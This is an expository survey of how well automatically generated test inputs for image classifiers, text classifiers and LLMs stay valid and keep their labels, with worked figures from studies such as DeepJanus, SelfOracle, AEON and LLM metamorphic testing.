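
cost(x) = |E(x) − E(x₀)| if the classifier's answer has changed, and ∞ if it hasn't

The best-scoring image is therefore one just past the point where the classifier's answer changes. Kang and colleagues wanted such borderline images, one of which could be either a 4 or a 9. When they switched off random neurons in the classifier, its answers varied about five times as much on these images as on ordinary test digits.

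The fourth test generator, Feature Perturbations, uses a generative adversarial network, in which two networks train against each other. One network, itself called the generator, produces images, and the other, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Feature Perturbations changes the outputs of the first layers of the image-producing network, which control broad features of the picture. Unlike Sinvad, it keeps the changed values within the range seen during training.

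DeepJanus, from Riccio and Tonella (2020), in *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, works on an explicit description of the digit. It first traces the digit as a series of Bézier curves. Each curve runs from a start point P₀ to an end point P₁, and two control points, C₁ and C₂, determine how it bends:

B(t) = (1 − t)³P₀ + 3(1 − t)²t C₁ + 3(1 − t)t² C₂ + t³P₁, for t from 0 to 1

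A mutation moves one of these four points. If it moves C₁ by one pixel, both ends of the curve stay fixed and no point between them moves more than 4/9 of a pixel. The stroke bulges slightly but stays smooth, and the background doesn't change. DeepJanus checks the new curves against its constraints, repeats the mutation until they pass, and converts them back to pixels. The method needs a good description of the subject, and its designers found none for varied photographs.

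### A threshold from ordinary images alone

One of the two validators was Dola and colleagues' autoencoder, which needs a second dataset of foreign images to set its threshold. The other, SelfOracle, needs only the training data. Stocco, Weiss and colleagues designed it to warn when a self-driving car enters unfamiliar conditions (*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, 2019).

SelfOracle also trains an autoencoder on ordinary images. It then measures the reconstruction error of each one, which is the average squared difference between the original pixels and the reconstructed ones. It fits a gamma distribution, a lopsided bell curve for positive quantities, to these errors. The tester chooses the share ε of ordinary images that the validator may wrongly reject, and the threshold follows:

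θ = F⁻¹(1 − ε)

F(x) is the share of the fitted distribution that lies below x. For one set of driving images, the fitted curve had a shape parameter of 15 and a rate of 392, so the mean error was 15/392, or about 0.038. If the validator is allowed to reject 1% of ordinary images, the threshold is about 0.065. Riccio and Tonella allowed only 0.01%, which raises the threshold to about 0.086. The tester controls how many ordinary images the validator rejects, but not how many bad ones it accepts.

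### Where people and validators disagreed

Each generator had to produce 100 misclassified handwritten digits from MNIST and 100 misclassified house numbers from SVHN. All except DeepJanus also had to produce 20 misclassified photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The seed images all showed a 5 for MNIST and SVHN, and a pizza for ImageNet. Two people labelled each image, with the option of answering that it showed no digit, house number or real object. The researchers dropped an image if the two disagreed on whether it was valid. The last column of the table gives the share of valid images that still showed a 5 or a pizza.

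| Images | Generator | Autoencoder validator accepted | SelfOracle accepted | People accepted | Kept the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | DeepXplore | 35% | 35% | 81% | 92% |
| Digits | DLFuzz | 37% | 85% | 100% | 99% |
| Digits | Sinvad | 97% | 100% | 100% | 58% |
| Digits | Feature Perturbations | 90% | 100% | 99% | 54% |
| Digits | DeepJanus | 97% | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| House numbers | DeepXplore | 51% | 99% | 77% | 79% |
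| House numbers | DLFuzz | 100% | 100% | 96% | 50% |
| House numbers | Sinvad | 100% | 100% | 90% | 9% |
| House numbers | Feature Perturbations | 99% | 100% | 81% | 46% |
| House numbers | DeepJanus | 0% | 1% | 61% | 9% |
| Photographs | DeepXplore | 100% | 100% | 90% | 94% |
| Photographs | DLFuzz | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Photographs | Sinvad | 100% | 100% | 60% | 83% |
| Photographs | Feature Perturbations | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

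People accepted 81% of DeepXplore's digits, but each validator accepted only 35%. Most of this gap comes from grey backgrounds, which people ignore. Grey backgrounds also lowered scores in Dola and colleagues' experiment.

The assessors agreed on 93 of DeepXplore's digits and rejected 18 of them. Both validators accepted all 18 and rejected most of the readable ones. The autoencoder validator matched the assessors on only 10 of the 93 images and SelfOracle on 15, far fewer than expected from random guessing. DeepXplore's lighting change had turned some digits almost completely black or white, and the validators probably accepted these because an almost uniform image is easy to reconstruct.

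For DeepJanus's house numbers, the researchers reused the curves designed for handwritten digits, so a colour photograph of a house number came out as a black-and-white outline. People recognised a house number in 61% of these images, but the validators accepted at most 1% because they were trained on colour photographs.

The validators made the opposite error on Sinvad's ImageNet pictures, accepting all of them while people accepted 60%. ImageNet is so varied that an autoencoder trained on it learns to reproduce almost any texture or edge, so it can also reconstruct a patchwork of familiar textures that shows no object. The foreign images for the autoencoder validator were photographs of celebrities' faces, which have similar textures, so no threshold separated them well from ImageNet images. The 60% figure is imprecise because the assessors agreed on only 10 of the 20 pictures and accepted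 six of those. The true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 88%.

Riccio and Tonella report that the validators matched human judgement 78% of the time on average, and call this a good match. But most of the images were valid, so a validator that accepted everything would have scored 88% by the same calculation. Validators are meant to catch invalid images, and these two caught few outside DeepJanus's house numbers, nearly all of which both rejected. People judged 65 of the other images invalid. The autoencoder validator caught 10 of those and SelfOracle caught none.

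### Readable images with the wrong label

Sinvad's house-number images show that a readable image is not always a usable test. People recognised 90% of them, but only 9% of those still showed a 5, or about 8% of the total. The 8% is a rough estimate, because the 90% covers only the 74 images on which the assessors agreed, and the 9% covers only the valid ones. Two people confirmed no more than about six of the 100 generated images as usable tests.

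The other readable images cause false alarms whenever the classifier correctly identifies the new digit. Neither validator can detect these cases because neither checks labels.

Sinvad's objective function makes such cases likely because it favors small changes to the latent code that change the classifier's answer, and it does not account for what a person would see. A good classifier changes its answer at roughly the point where the digit itself changes, so the smallest change to the code that produces a new answer often produces a different digit too.

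Validity rates therefore depend on the classifier as well as the generator. Riccio and Tonella tested DeepJanus on two digit classifiers, one 99.1% accurate and the other 84.3%. The more accurate classifier's failures were more likely to be invalid. People recognised the seed's digit in 69 of its 90 failures, and some of the others were hard for anyone to read. As a classifier improves, a generator of this kind finds fewer real errors, and a larger share of the failures it reports are invalid.

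Some labels may have been lost because the seed images were already hard to read. DLFuzz's changes are barely visible, and 99% of its valid handwritten digits kept their label, but only 50% of its house numbers did. Many of the house-number photographs, which come from the SVHN dataset, are blurred or include parts of neighbouring digits. Asking the same people to label the unaltered seeds would show how many they misread even without the mutation.

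Pixel changes generally kept labels better, but they produce nothing very new. Riccio and Tonella suggest combining the methods by creating new images with a generative model, filtering them, and using the ones that pass as seeds for a pixel-based generator. A person could label each new seed once, and the small pixel changes would probably preserve that label in many tests.

### One search with three generative models

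Sinvad and Feature Perturbations differ in both their search and their generative model, so comparing them can't separate the effect of the search from that of the model. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, used the same search with variational autoencoders, adversarial networks and diffusion models. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images in small steps, so it can start from pure noise and produce a picture. The researchers used Stable Diffusion, which also takes a written description of the desired picture.

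The search begins with the latent code of an image that the classifier labels correctly. It creates 25 random variations, draws them all and gives each image a fitness:

fitness = (score of the expected class) − (highest score of any other class)

If the classifier gives a digit a score of 0.70 for "5" and 0.20 for "3", the fitness is 0.50. If a variation scores 0.42 for "5" and 0.47 for "3", its fitness is −0.05. A negative value means that the classifier has changed its answer, so the search stops and reports a failure. Otherwise it keeps the ten variations with the lowest fitness and replaces the other 15. Each replacement takes the first part of its code from one survivor and the rest from another, and then mutates:

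z′ = z + δε

Here z is the code, ε is a list of random numbers from a normal distribution and δ is the step size. The step size doubles after each round without progress, so ten such rounds in a row enlarge it about a thousandfold. It returns to its starting value when the fitness improves. The program also clamps the code by moving any number outside the range seen in training back to the edge of that range. Clamping treats each number separately, so it can't prevent a strange combination of ordinary values.

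Maryam and colleagues tried 100 starting codes per model and task, with up to 250 rounds for each. They used two starting step sizes, a ten-thousandth and a thousandth of the range of the codes. The human check had 364 participants, again with two per image. In each table cell, the first number is how many failures both people judged valid, and the second is how many of those kept their label.

| Task | Starting step | Autoencoder | Adversarial network | Diffusion model |
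|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | small | 2, 2 | 6, 5 | 20, 6 |
| Handwritten digits | large | 73, 36 | 67, 42 | 35, 12 |
| House numbers | small | 17, 7 | 11, 5 | 26, 15 |
| House numbers | large | 26, 8 | 30, 15 | 22, 4 |
| CIFAR-10 animals and vehicles | small | 17, 5 | 21, 4 | 47, 29 |
| CIFAR-10 animals and vehicles | large | 12, 4 | 22, 5 | 54, 37 |
| ImageNet teddy bears | small | 11, 9 | 63, 23 | 79, 39 |
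| ImageNet teddy bears | large | 14, 9 | 71, 23 | 82, 46 |
| ImageNet pizzas | small | 23, 21 | 77, 36 | 70, 65 |
| ImageNet pizzas | large | 20, 15 | 86, 44 | 73, 63 |

The adversarial network produced the most usable tests for handwritten digits, with 42 from 100 starting codes. It tied with the diffusion model for house numbers, and the diffusion model produced clearly more for everything else. The validity percentages in this study are not comparable with those in the earlier one, because Maryam and colleagues divide by all the failures, including those on which the two people disagreed.

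The best model depends on the dataset partly because the search can only start from an image that the classifier recognises. The autoencoder produced such an image for 99 of 100 handwritten digits but only 14 of 100 teddy bears, because it generates complex images poorly. Most of its few valid teddy bears and pizzas kept their labels, including 21 of its 23 valid pizzas at the small step. The classifier failed on these pizzas after an average of 13 rounds, compared with 173 for the adversarial network, so the search probably had little time to change them.

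The diffusion model had already learned from a huge number of colour pictures, which helps with teddy bears, but it had to adapt to tiny greyscale digits. At the large step, both people accepted only 40% of its failing digits. Its lead on ImageNet may also be partly due to specialisation, because the researchers adapted it separately to teddy bears and to pizzas, while the adversarial network covered all 1,000 classes.

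Maryam and colleagues found no clear evidence that larger steps harm validity or labels. That holds for the table as a whole, but the diffusion model produced only 4 usable house-number images at the larger step, down from 15 at the smaller one. So a tester should try several step sizes on a small sample and have people check the results.

Speed matters too, because each round of the search generates 25 images. The autoencoder took about 0.3 milliseconds to generate a digit, and the diffusion model took almost a second. A search that uses all 250 rounds generates 6,250 images, which takes about two seconds with the autoencoder and 100 minutes with the diffusion model.

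### Pulling codes towards the average

Clamping only affects extreme codes. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, tested a stronger restriction called truncation, which moves every code towards the average code w̄:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

If ψ is 1, the codes don't change. If ψ is 0.6, each code moves to 60% of its original distance from the average. Codes near the average tend to give typical, clear pictures, because the model was trained on many similar ones.

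The researchers applied this to StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network. They mixed the code of one class with that of a rival class and used binary search to find the least mixing that changed the classifier's prediction. People then judged whether each image was plausible for its class.

Without truncation, 11 of 25 digits passed. With truncation at ψ = 0.6, 20 passed, and the generator needed fewer starting codes (455 instead of 504). The gain in passing digits is probably real, although 0.6 was the best of five settings and only 17 passed at 0.5. On CIFAR-10, the number of images that passed rose from 13 to 17, which could easily be chance. Pictures of clothing gained little because 23 of 25 had already passed without truncation.

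Truncation also makes the tests more alike. The average perceptual distance between valid digits, which measures how different they look, fell from 0.194 to 0.152. Dola and colleagues' method of rewarding typical images has the same drawback.

### Editing real photographs

Many testers already have real photographs and want to see the same scenes in snow or at night. Diffusion models can make such changes from a written instruction. Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025), in *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, worked with a company that looks for defects in power lines. The company had 847 photographs from South Korea and wanted to know how well its system would work in Canadian weather. InstructPix2Pix added rain, fog and snow to each photograph at three strengths.

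Two trained labellers looked for distortion, missing parts and invented objects. The company's experts then checked whether the defects had survived, because an edit that repairs a cracked insulator changes the correct answer. The researchers removed the images on which the labellers disagreed. Only 54.2% of the remaining 6,493 images were valid. Some of the invalid ones showed such heavy snow that even an expert couldn't have found a defect.

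Edited driving scenes had similar problems. *AUTOMT* (Liang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to turn traffic laws into test rules, such as "if a red light appears at an intersection, the car should slow down". The tool picks a rule that suits a recorded scene, edits the first image and generates a short video from it. It only checks whether the car's behaviour changes as the rule requires, so it doesn't need the correct steering angle or speed.

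AutoMT checks that the road type in each of its videos stays the same, the rule is consistent, and the requested change is visible. Only 41% of the German scenes and 48% of the Californian ones passed all three checks. Most of the rest failed because the requested change wasn't visible. Fifteen licensed drivers then rated 118 of the scenes that had passed, and 64.5% scored above neutral for realism. If the rated scenes are typical of those that passed, fewer than a third of all generated scenes both passed the automatic checks and looked reasonably realistic.

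The drivers also judged whether the driving system had behaved sensibly, and they agreed with AutoMT's rules in 66.2% of cases. Random judgments with the same violation rates would have agreed in about 50%. AutoMT reported a violation in 44.1% of cases, and the drivers saw nothing wrong in a third of those. In one, the system kept its speed after AutoMT added snow, but the drivers thought the road was still safe enough. AutoMT also missed violations, as when the system slowed down for an added red light, which satisfied the rule, but the drivers expected it to stop.

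Some edits changed more than instructed. When AutoMT added pedestrians to one street, the editing model also removed several trees. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* limits such changes in driving scenes by giving Stable Diffusion a segmentation map from a real KITTI scene, which labels the road, cars and other parts of the picture. This should preserve the layout, but it can't protect details missing from the map, such as the colour of a traffic light.

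### Validators trained on human labels

Checking by hand whether thousands of edited images are valid is slow, so Ghobari and colleagues built HiL-TV, a validator that learns from a person's decisions on some of the images. It compares each edited image with its original using 13 measures, some based on pixels and others on features that a trained network extracts. A simple classifier then learns which combinations of values go with valid edits.

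The person first labels a small random sample. The classifier trains on it and predicts labels for the rest, and the program accepts every prediction whose confidence exceeds a chosen threshold. The program then shows the person a random selection of the remaining images, retrains the classifier on the new labels and repeats until no images remain.

| Images | Share labelled by a person | Accuracy over all images |
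|---|---|---|
| Power lines | 19.5% | 96% |
| Power lines | 43.0% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10 | 48.8% | 96% |
| CIFAR-10 | 82.1% | 99% |

These accuracies include the images that the person labelled, which count as correct by definition. All the errors in the first row are therefore among the 80.5% of images that the program labelled, so its own accuracy is about 95%. In the third row, it is about 92%. That is still much better than accepting every image, which would be correct for 54% of the power-line images and 81% of the CIFAR-10 images. The CIFAR-10 labels may contain errors, because people had at most a fifth of a second to label each picture.

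Combining several measures raised accuracy by an average of 15 points over both datasets, compared with using an autoencoder's reconstruction error alone. For the power lines, that error had almost no correlation with human judgement (0.02), while the similarity of features from a trained network had a correlation of 0.78. Ghobari and colleagues attribute the weak correlation to the autoencoder's design, which they had not adapted to these images, but the ImageNet results suggest that the problem is more general. Asking a person about the uncertain images raised accuracy by 7.5 points more than asking about a random sample of the same size.

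When HiL-TV accepts a high-confidence prediction, nobody checks that image again, so any mistake stays in the test set. A tester could estimate how common such mistakes are by checking a random sample of the accepted images.

The method also depends on consistent labels. The power-line labellers had about three hours of training and reached an agreement of 0.69, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers then dropped the images the labellers disagreed on, which probably removed many of the hardest cases and made the validator look more accurate than it would be in use. The drivers who rated realism for AutoMT reached only 0.27 on a similar scale. A validator trained on such ratings would learn mostly noise, so the tester would first need to ask raters a narrower question, such as whether the new pedestrian is visible and the rest of the street is unchanged.

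## Sentences whose meaning changes under mutation

A generator can change an image by an amount too small to see, for example by raising a pixel value from 120 to 121. Text is discrete, so every mutation adds, removes or replaces something that a reader can see, and changing a single word can reverse the correct label. Removing "not" from "I do not like the movie" turns a negative review into a positive one, so a generator that keeps the seed's label would count the correct answer as a failure. Checks on grammar and word overlap would both accept the new sentence, because it is grammatical and keeps five of the six original words.

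The search is also harder because words can't be changed in small steps. A network converts each word to a vector, a list of numbers, and a program can calculate which small shift of that vector would most affect the network's answer. But the shifted vector almost never belongs to a real word, so generators have to try whole words instead. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, a ten-word sentence has about 300,000 variants in which one word differs and about 40 billion in which two do. Most are nonsense, so a word-substitution generator needs a source of plausible substitutes and constraints on which ones it may use.

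### Substitutes and constraints

*AEON* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2022) examined four generators with very different constraints. One, BAE, gets its substitutes from BERT, a language model that predicts a hidden word from the words around it.

| Generator | Source of substitutes | Constraints |
|---|---|---|
| GA | words with similar vectors | share of words changed, distance between vectors, grammar score from a language model |
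| BAE | BERT's predictions | distance between vectors, part of speech |
| PSO | a database of word meanings | none |
| Checklist | fixed rules, such as changing a name or expanding a contraction | number of changes |

None of these constraints tests the label directly. PSO changed "Ultimately this is a frustrating patchwork" to "Ultimately this is a sparkling patchwork", which reverses the opinion. A part-of-speech check would have accepted the change, because both words are adjectives.

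Even a dictionary of synonyms is an unreliable source of replacements, since most words have several senses. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, give the example of a review that reads "I highly recommend it". "Commend" is a synonym of "recommend" here, but "urge" is a synonym only in another sense, as when a travel agent recommends staying at home. Chiang and Lee checked 26,600 replacements by PWWS, a generator that uses such a dictionary without distinguishing between senses. Only 20.2% of the new words matched the original sense, and 75.4% belonged to a different one. These figures are approximate because a program determined the senses, but the gap is large.

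BERT is a worse source of synonyms, because a word can fit a gap without meaning the same as the original. Both "great" and "awful" complete "The movie was ___". Chiang and Lee found an average of only 0.08 synonyms in the right sense among BERT's top 30 predictions for a hidden word.

The usual filters let many bad substitutes through. Chiang and Lee tested word vectors adjusted to keep opposites apart. These vectors separated synonyms from opposites almost perfectly, but they distinguished the right sense of a word from a wrong one poorly. Vectors for whole passages could not even separate opposites, since replacing words with their opposites left a passage's vector about as close to the original as replacing them with synonyms did. A grammar checker also performed badly, reporting an average of 0.97 errors per text after the researchers had put an average of 4.37 verbs into the wrong form.

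### How many failures people rejected

Huang and colleagues ran the four generators on five collections of text, with 400 seeds for each combination, producing 8,000 mutated texts. The systems under test were BERT-based classifiers that judge whether a review is positive, whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, or whether two questions mean the same thing. The classifiers changed their answers on 3,262 of the mutated texts, and the generators counted these as failures.

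The researchers drew 500 of these failures, 100 per collection, and recruited 150 people with university degrees and English as their first language. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how natural each text was and how well it kept the original meaning, and they labelled it themselves. Three people answered each question. Participants judged that 71% of the failures had changed the meaning and 57% were unnatural; 85% had at least one of these defects, so about 43% had both. In 44% of cases the majority chose a different label from the seed's, and Huang and colleagues counted these as false alarms.

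At least 27% of the failures therefore changed the meaning but kept the label. A label reflects only part of a sentence's meaning, so a constraint that suits one task may be too loose for another. For example, if a mutation changes where a reviewer watched a film from home to the cinema, the review is just as positive but now implies that the reviewer went out.

The 44% is a share of the reported failures, not of all the mutated texts, and it may be slightly too high. When a task has only two labels and people reject the seed's label, the model's different answer must be right. But the sentence-implication task has three labels, so the model's answer and the seed's label can both be wrong, and a few of the "false alarms" may be real errors.

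People also disagree with the labels of texts that nobody has altered. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) surveyed 378 people on a mix of original and mutated reviews. The participants gave the expected label to 88.8% of the originals and 71.9% of the mutated texts with which nine generators had fooled a classifier. Mutation thus accounts for about 17 of the 28 percentage points of disagreement on the mutated texts.

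The results for individual generators suggest that the source of the substitute words matters at least as much as the number of constraints. People gave the expected label to 84.2% of GA's texts, 63.5% of PSO's and 55.4% of BAE's, when guessing would give about 50%. BAE has two constraints and PSO has none, but PSO takes its substitutes from a database of word meanings, while BAE uses any words that fit the surrounding text.

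Stricter thresholds help, but they also remove most of the failures that generators find. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, used human judgements to set the thresholds for two synonym-based generators. The share of seeds for which the generators could find a failure then fell by more than 70 percentage points.

### AEON's two scores

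Huang and colleagues built AEON to filter out defective tests automatically. Its first score measures whether the meaning has changed. A comparison of whole texts is insensitive to this because nearly all the words are the same. AEON therefore finds each changed word and compares a small window around it, normally five words or word fragments, with the same window in the original. It uses vectors from BERT, which depend on a word's neighbours. The similarity of two vectors is at most 1, which means that they point in the same direction. The score is

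meaning = 0.1 × (lowest window similarity) + 0.2 × (average window similarity) + 0.7 × (similarity of the whole texts)

In one test, BAE started from the question "Is it OK to leave an iPhone plugged into the charger after 100% charged?" and replaced "charged" with "indicted". A dictionary lists the two as synonyms because both can mean "formally accused", but "charged" next to "100%" refers to a battery. Suppose the whole texts have a similarity of 0.96 and the windows around the changed word only 0.70. With a single change, the lowest and average window similarities are equal, so the score is 0.3 × 0.70 + 0.7 × 0.96, or about 0.88. AEON rejects the test because its threshold for pairs of questions is 0.91, although the test would have passed on whole-text similarity alone.

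The second score measures naturalness. AEON hides each word in turn and has BERT calculate the probability of that word in that position:

naturalness = 0.6 × (lowest word probability) + 0.4 × (average word probability)

The naturalness threshold is 0.21. If one word has a probability near zero, the text passes only if the average exceeds about 0.52. This rule catches phrases such as "costly of our respect", which PSO made from "worthy of our respect", but it may also reject a correct sentence that contains a rare surname. The naturalness and meaning scores detect different defects. When PSO changed a "powerful" film to a "terrible" one, the sentence still read smoothly and just passed the naturalness check with a score of 0.22. Its meaning score was 0.58, far below the threshold of 0.87 for reviews.

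The scores agreed moderately with human judgments. Given one text that people thought had kept its meaning and one that they thought had not, the meaning score ranked them correctly about 75% of the time, averaged over the five collections, compared with 50% for guessing. The naturalness score reached 63%. Huang and colleagues also report an average correlation of about 0.92 between the meaning score and human ratings. Scores for single texts could hardly correlate that strongly and still rank a quarter of the pairs wrongly, so the correlation probably uses averages over groups of texts.

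AEON performed worst on pairs of questions, scoring 63%. On the same pairs, counting the neurons that the mutated text strongly activated but the original did not activate scored 76%. A change in neuron activity can apparently help detect a change in meaning, although neuron coverage is a poor target for a search.

Filtering with both scores cut the share of failures that were false alarms from 44% to 26.2%. The researchers don't report how many real errors the filter discarded.

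They also retrained a classifier of film reviews on failures, adding texts equal to between 5% and 25% of the training set. At every amount, choosing the failures with the best AEON scores gave higher accuracy than choosing at random. With random choice, accuracy soon fell as more texts were added, presumably because many had wrong labels. The retrained classifiers also resisted attacks better when AEON had chosen the texts. This is weaker evidence, because the attack was PWWS, which usually picks words with the wrong sense, so a classifier may resist it by ignoring real changes in meaning.

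### Tests written by language models

Large language models (LLMs) can rewrite a whole sentence fluently, which removes many of the grammatical defects. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (Chen and Besenk, 2026) used a 20-billion-parameter LLM to test small classifiers of film reviews, news and software bug reports. Its program first hides each word of a seed in turn to find the one that most affects the classifier's answer. The LLM then removes or weakens that word, or adds a distracting one elsewhere.

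Two other language models check the result. One estimates the probability P that one text follows from another, and the program takes the lower of the two directions:

score = min(P(new text follows from original), P(original follows from new text))

Entailment must be checked in both directions. "I watched the film at home" entails "I watched the film", but the reverse is not true, so the lower of the two scores reveals the missing detail. The second model measures how much less probable the new wording is than the original, to reject clumsy text.

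Without these checks, deleting the most influential word changed one classifier's answers on 17.57% of the mutated film reviews. After the checks, only 1.71% still counted as failures. Most of the apparent failures were therefore in texts that the checks had rejected as defective.

People then judged a sample of the mutated texts. Of the 189 that had passed the check on meaning, 10 (about 5%) had changed their label. The check also rejected 108 texts, 66 of which had kept their label. The false-alarm rate among failures could be much higher than 5%, because the sample included texts on which the classifier had not failed. Even the LLM's best kind of mutation produced verified failures for only 4.6% of its texts on average. Suppose 1,000 accepted texts include 50 failures and 53 changed labels. If the classifier correctly predicts the new label for half of those 53, about 26 of the 50 failures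 are false alarms.

The threshold for meaning is also very low. A text passes if the lower probability exceeds 0.08. Chen and Besenk chose this value based on how many failures remained at each setting, not on human labels. One of their examples changes "It provides a fresh perspective" to "It provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective". The changed sentence scores 0.65 and passes both checks, although many readers would no longer call it positive.

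The LLM improved the fluency of the tests more reliably than the accuracy of their labels. When a simple program inserted distracting words at random, people judged 21.7% of the texts fluent and 81.0% to have kept their label. When the LLM worked such words into the sentence, they judged 77.0% fluent, but only 78.1% to have kept their label. Wrong labels are harder to spot in fluent tests, so the remaining false alarms can take more work to find.

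False alarms are also common when the system under test is itself an LLM. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2, using 36 rules about how two answers should relate. One rule requires the same answer to a question and its paraphrase, and another requires a different answer after a negation. The models broke a rule in 18% of tests. The researchers checked more than 900 of these violations by hand and judged 38% to be false alarms. The false-alarm rate ranged from 0% to 70% depending on the rule and task, according to *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes the testing tool.

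Faulty mutations were the most common cause of false alarms. A rule that adds spelling mistakes turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about Chile, which few people could decipher. Synonyms caused trouble in some tasks but not in others. Replacing "tallest building" with "highest building" doesn't affect the answer to a question, but swapping "great" and "superb" matters when the task is to rate how positive a review is, because "superb" is stronger. Other false alarms came from comparing the answers. Charles II was both the son and the successor of Charles I, and the program counted a switch between these two correct answers as an error.

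Repeating the tests doesn't remove the false alarms that faulty mutations cause. LLMs often answer differently when asked twice, so Cho and colleagues reran every violation nine times. Only 21% of the real errors recurred in all ten runs, compared with 46% of the false alarms from faulty mutations. Rerunning the model doesn't repair a faulty question, so a tester who kept only the failures that recurred every time would keep a larger share of these false alarms than of the real errors.

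### Paraphrased questions and reworded instructions

Many studies test LLMs by rewording existing exam questions with known answers. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), two seven-billion-parameter models lost 6 to 10 percentage points of accuracy on paraphrased science questions. *RoParQ* (2025) reports that larger models generally answer paraphrases more consistently, though gaps remain.

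Such a drop can come from the model, from a paraphrase that changed the question, or from a program that marked the answer wrongly. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) addresses the second cause by analysing only paraphrases that passed a check for equal meaning. Those that caused errors were about as long and complex as the harmless ones, so difficult wording alone doesn't explain the errors.

The marking method can matter even more. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the same questions with 12 different instructions. On one set of science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points, when marking was based on the probabilities the model assigned to the answer options. When another LLM instead compared the written answers with the correct one, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points, so nearly all the apparent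 sensitivity had come from the marking.

An average can still hide changes on individual questions, because gains on some cancel losses on others. Hua and colleagues also had people mark answers to 50 questions from each of six collections. For 27% of the questions, the answers were right under some of the 12 instructions and wrong under others. Rewording may therefore have little effect on a ranking of models and still produce many individual failures for a test generator to find.

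The LLMs that mark answers are sensitive to wording too. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, gave 25 such judges 880 items, each with two versions of the instruction. One version might ask whether a statement is "factually correct" and the other whether it is "accurate". Because a judge may also contradict itself when nothing has changed, the researchers repeated one version exactly and calculated

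effect of rewording = (agreement between the two versions) − (agreement between exact repeats)

One small Llama model rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5. Its result was 0.668 − 1.000, or about −0.33, which means that rewording changed a third of its ratings. The average effect was −0.18 for coherence and −0.06 for factual accuracy.

Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of this benchmark, partly because one instruction reversed the meaning of the answers. A judge that answered both versions correctly appeared inconsistent, which inflated the disagreement for every judge. The mistake had the same effect as deleting "not" from a review and keeping its original label.

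### Checkers with the same blind spots

When an LLM both writes and checks tests for another LLM, the two may misunderstand the same sentences. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models often give the same wrong answers, especially if they are accurate or share a developer or base architecture. Adding judges doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In an example from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), eight of ten judges agree, but three of the eight share a weakness, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

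Weaknesses shared by the checker and the model mainly hide errors rather than cause false alarms. A false alarm occurs only if a mutation changes the correct label and the model gets the new label right, but the checker misses the change. If both miss the change, the model keeps its old answer and passes a test it should have failed.

The checker can also discard real failures. Suppose a model wrongly changes its answer on 50 of 1,000 sound paraphrases. If the checker rejects a fifth of all sound paraphrases and its errors are unrelated to the model's, it would discard about 10 of these failures and leave 40. If it tends to make errors on the same wording as the model, it might discard 40 and leave 10, and the developer would conclude that the model is much more robust than it is. A low rate of false alarms therefore doesn't prove that the checker is good.

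Negation is a likely shared weakness, and it is also the easiest way to reverse a label. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) found that both open and commercial models still struggle with negated questions. They tend to fall back on one particular alternative answer, and they often fail to change their answer when that alternative is the one they should now reject. LLMs also make mistakes when writing negations. In *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (2025), a model asked to reverse a statement's meaning sometimes produced a double negative.

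Studies of test generation have largely not measured the overlap between checker and model. Cho and colleagues used Hermes 2 to write the more complex mutations and also tested it. Its share of real errors was similar to that of the other two models, so the double role had no obvious effect on false alarms, but this comparison can't reveal hidden errors. Chen and Besenk used different models for writing, checking and testing, but acknowledge that the models' biases may still be correlated. Bellibatlu and colleagues asked models whether their reworded instructions were equivalent, and all agreed that they were. They disregarded this result because the checkers had access to the program that generated the instructions and to its equivalence tests.

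People should therefore check samples of both the rejected texts and the reported failures. Checking only the failures would reveal false alarms but miss any errors on texts that the checker had rejected.

### What a grammar can guarantee

Testers have better tools for mutating program code than for mutating reviews. A programming language's grammar can ensure that every bracket closes and every statement has the right parts, and a compiler can then reject code with other errors, such as using a variable before declaring it. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) uses the share of mutated programs that compile as one of its measures of validity. No comparable check exists for reviews, because whether readers understand a sentence correctly doesn't depend only on its grammar.

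Code also has exactly defined behaviour, so some mutations are certain to preserve it. Renaming a variable everywhere to a name the program doesn't already use, for example, never changes the result. But a mutation can follow the grammar and still change what the code does. In C, "y = x++" and "y = ++x" are both legal, yet the first stores the old value of x in y and the second stores the new one. LLMs often miss such differences. In *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026), 37 of the models' wrong judgements about whether two programs were equivalent involved language-specific rules, mainly for these operators.

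Code that runs can still do the wrong thing. PKCS#1 v1.5 is a cryptography standard that includes an exact data format. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLMs in Aiding Compliance Testing of PKCS#1-v1.5* (2026) altered the format's grammar in 1,500 ways and had an LLM write a script to generate data for each altered version. Of these scripts, 99.8% ran, but only 17.5% followed the altered grammar correctly. Some of the altered grammars contradicted themselves, so no script could have followed them fully. In another 18% of cases, the script ignored part of a grammar that it could have followed.

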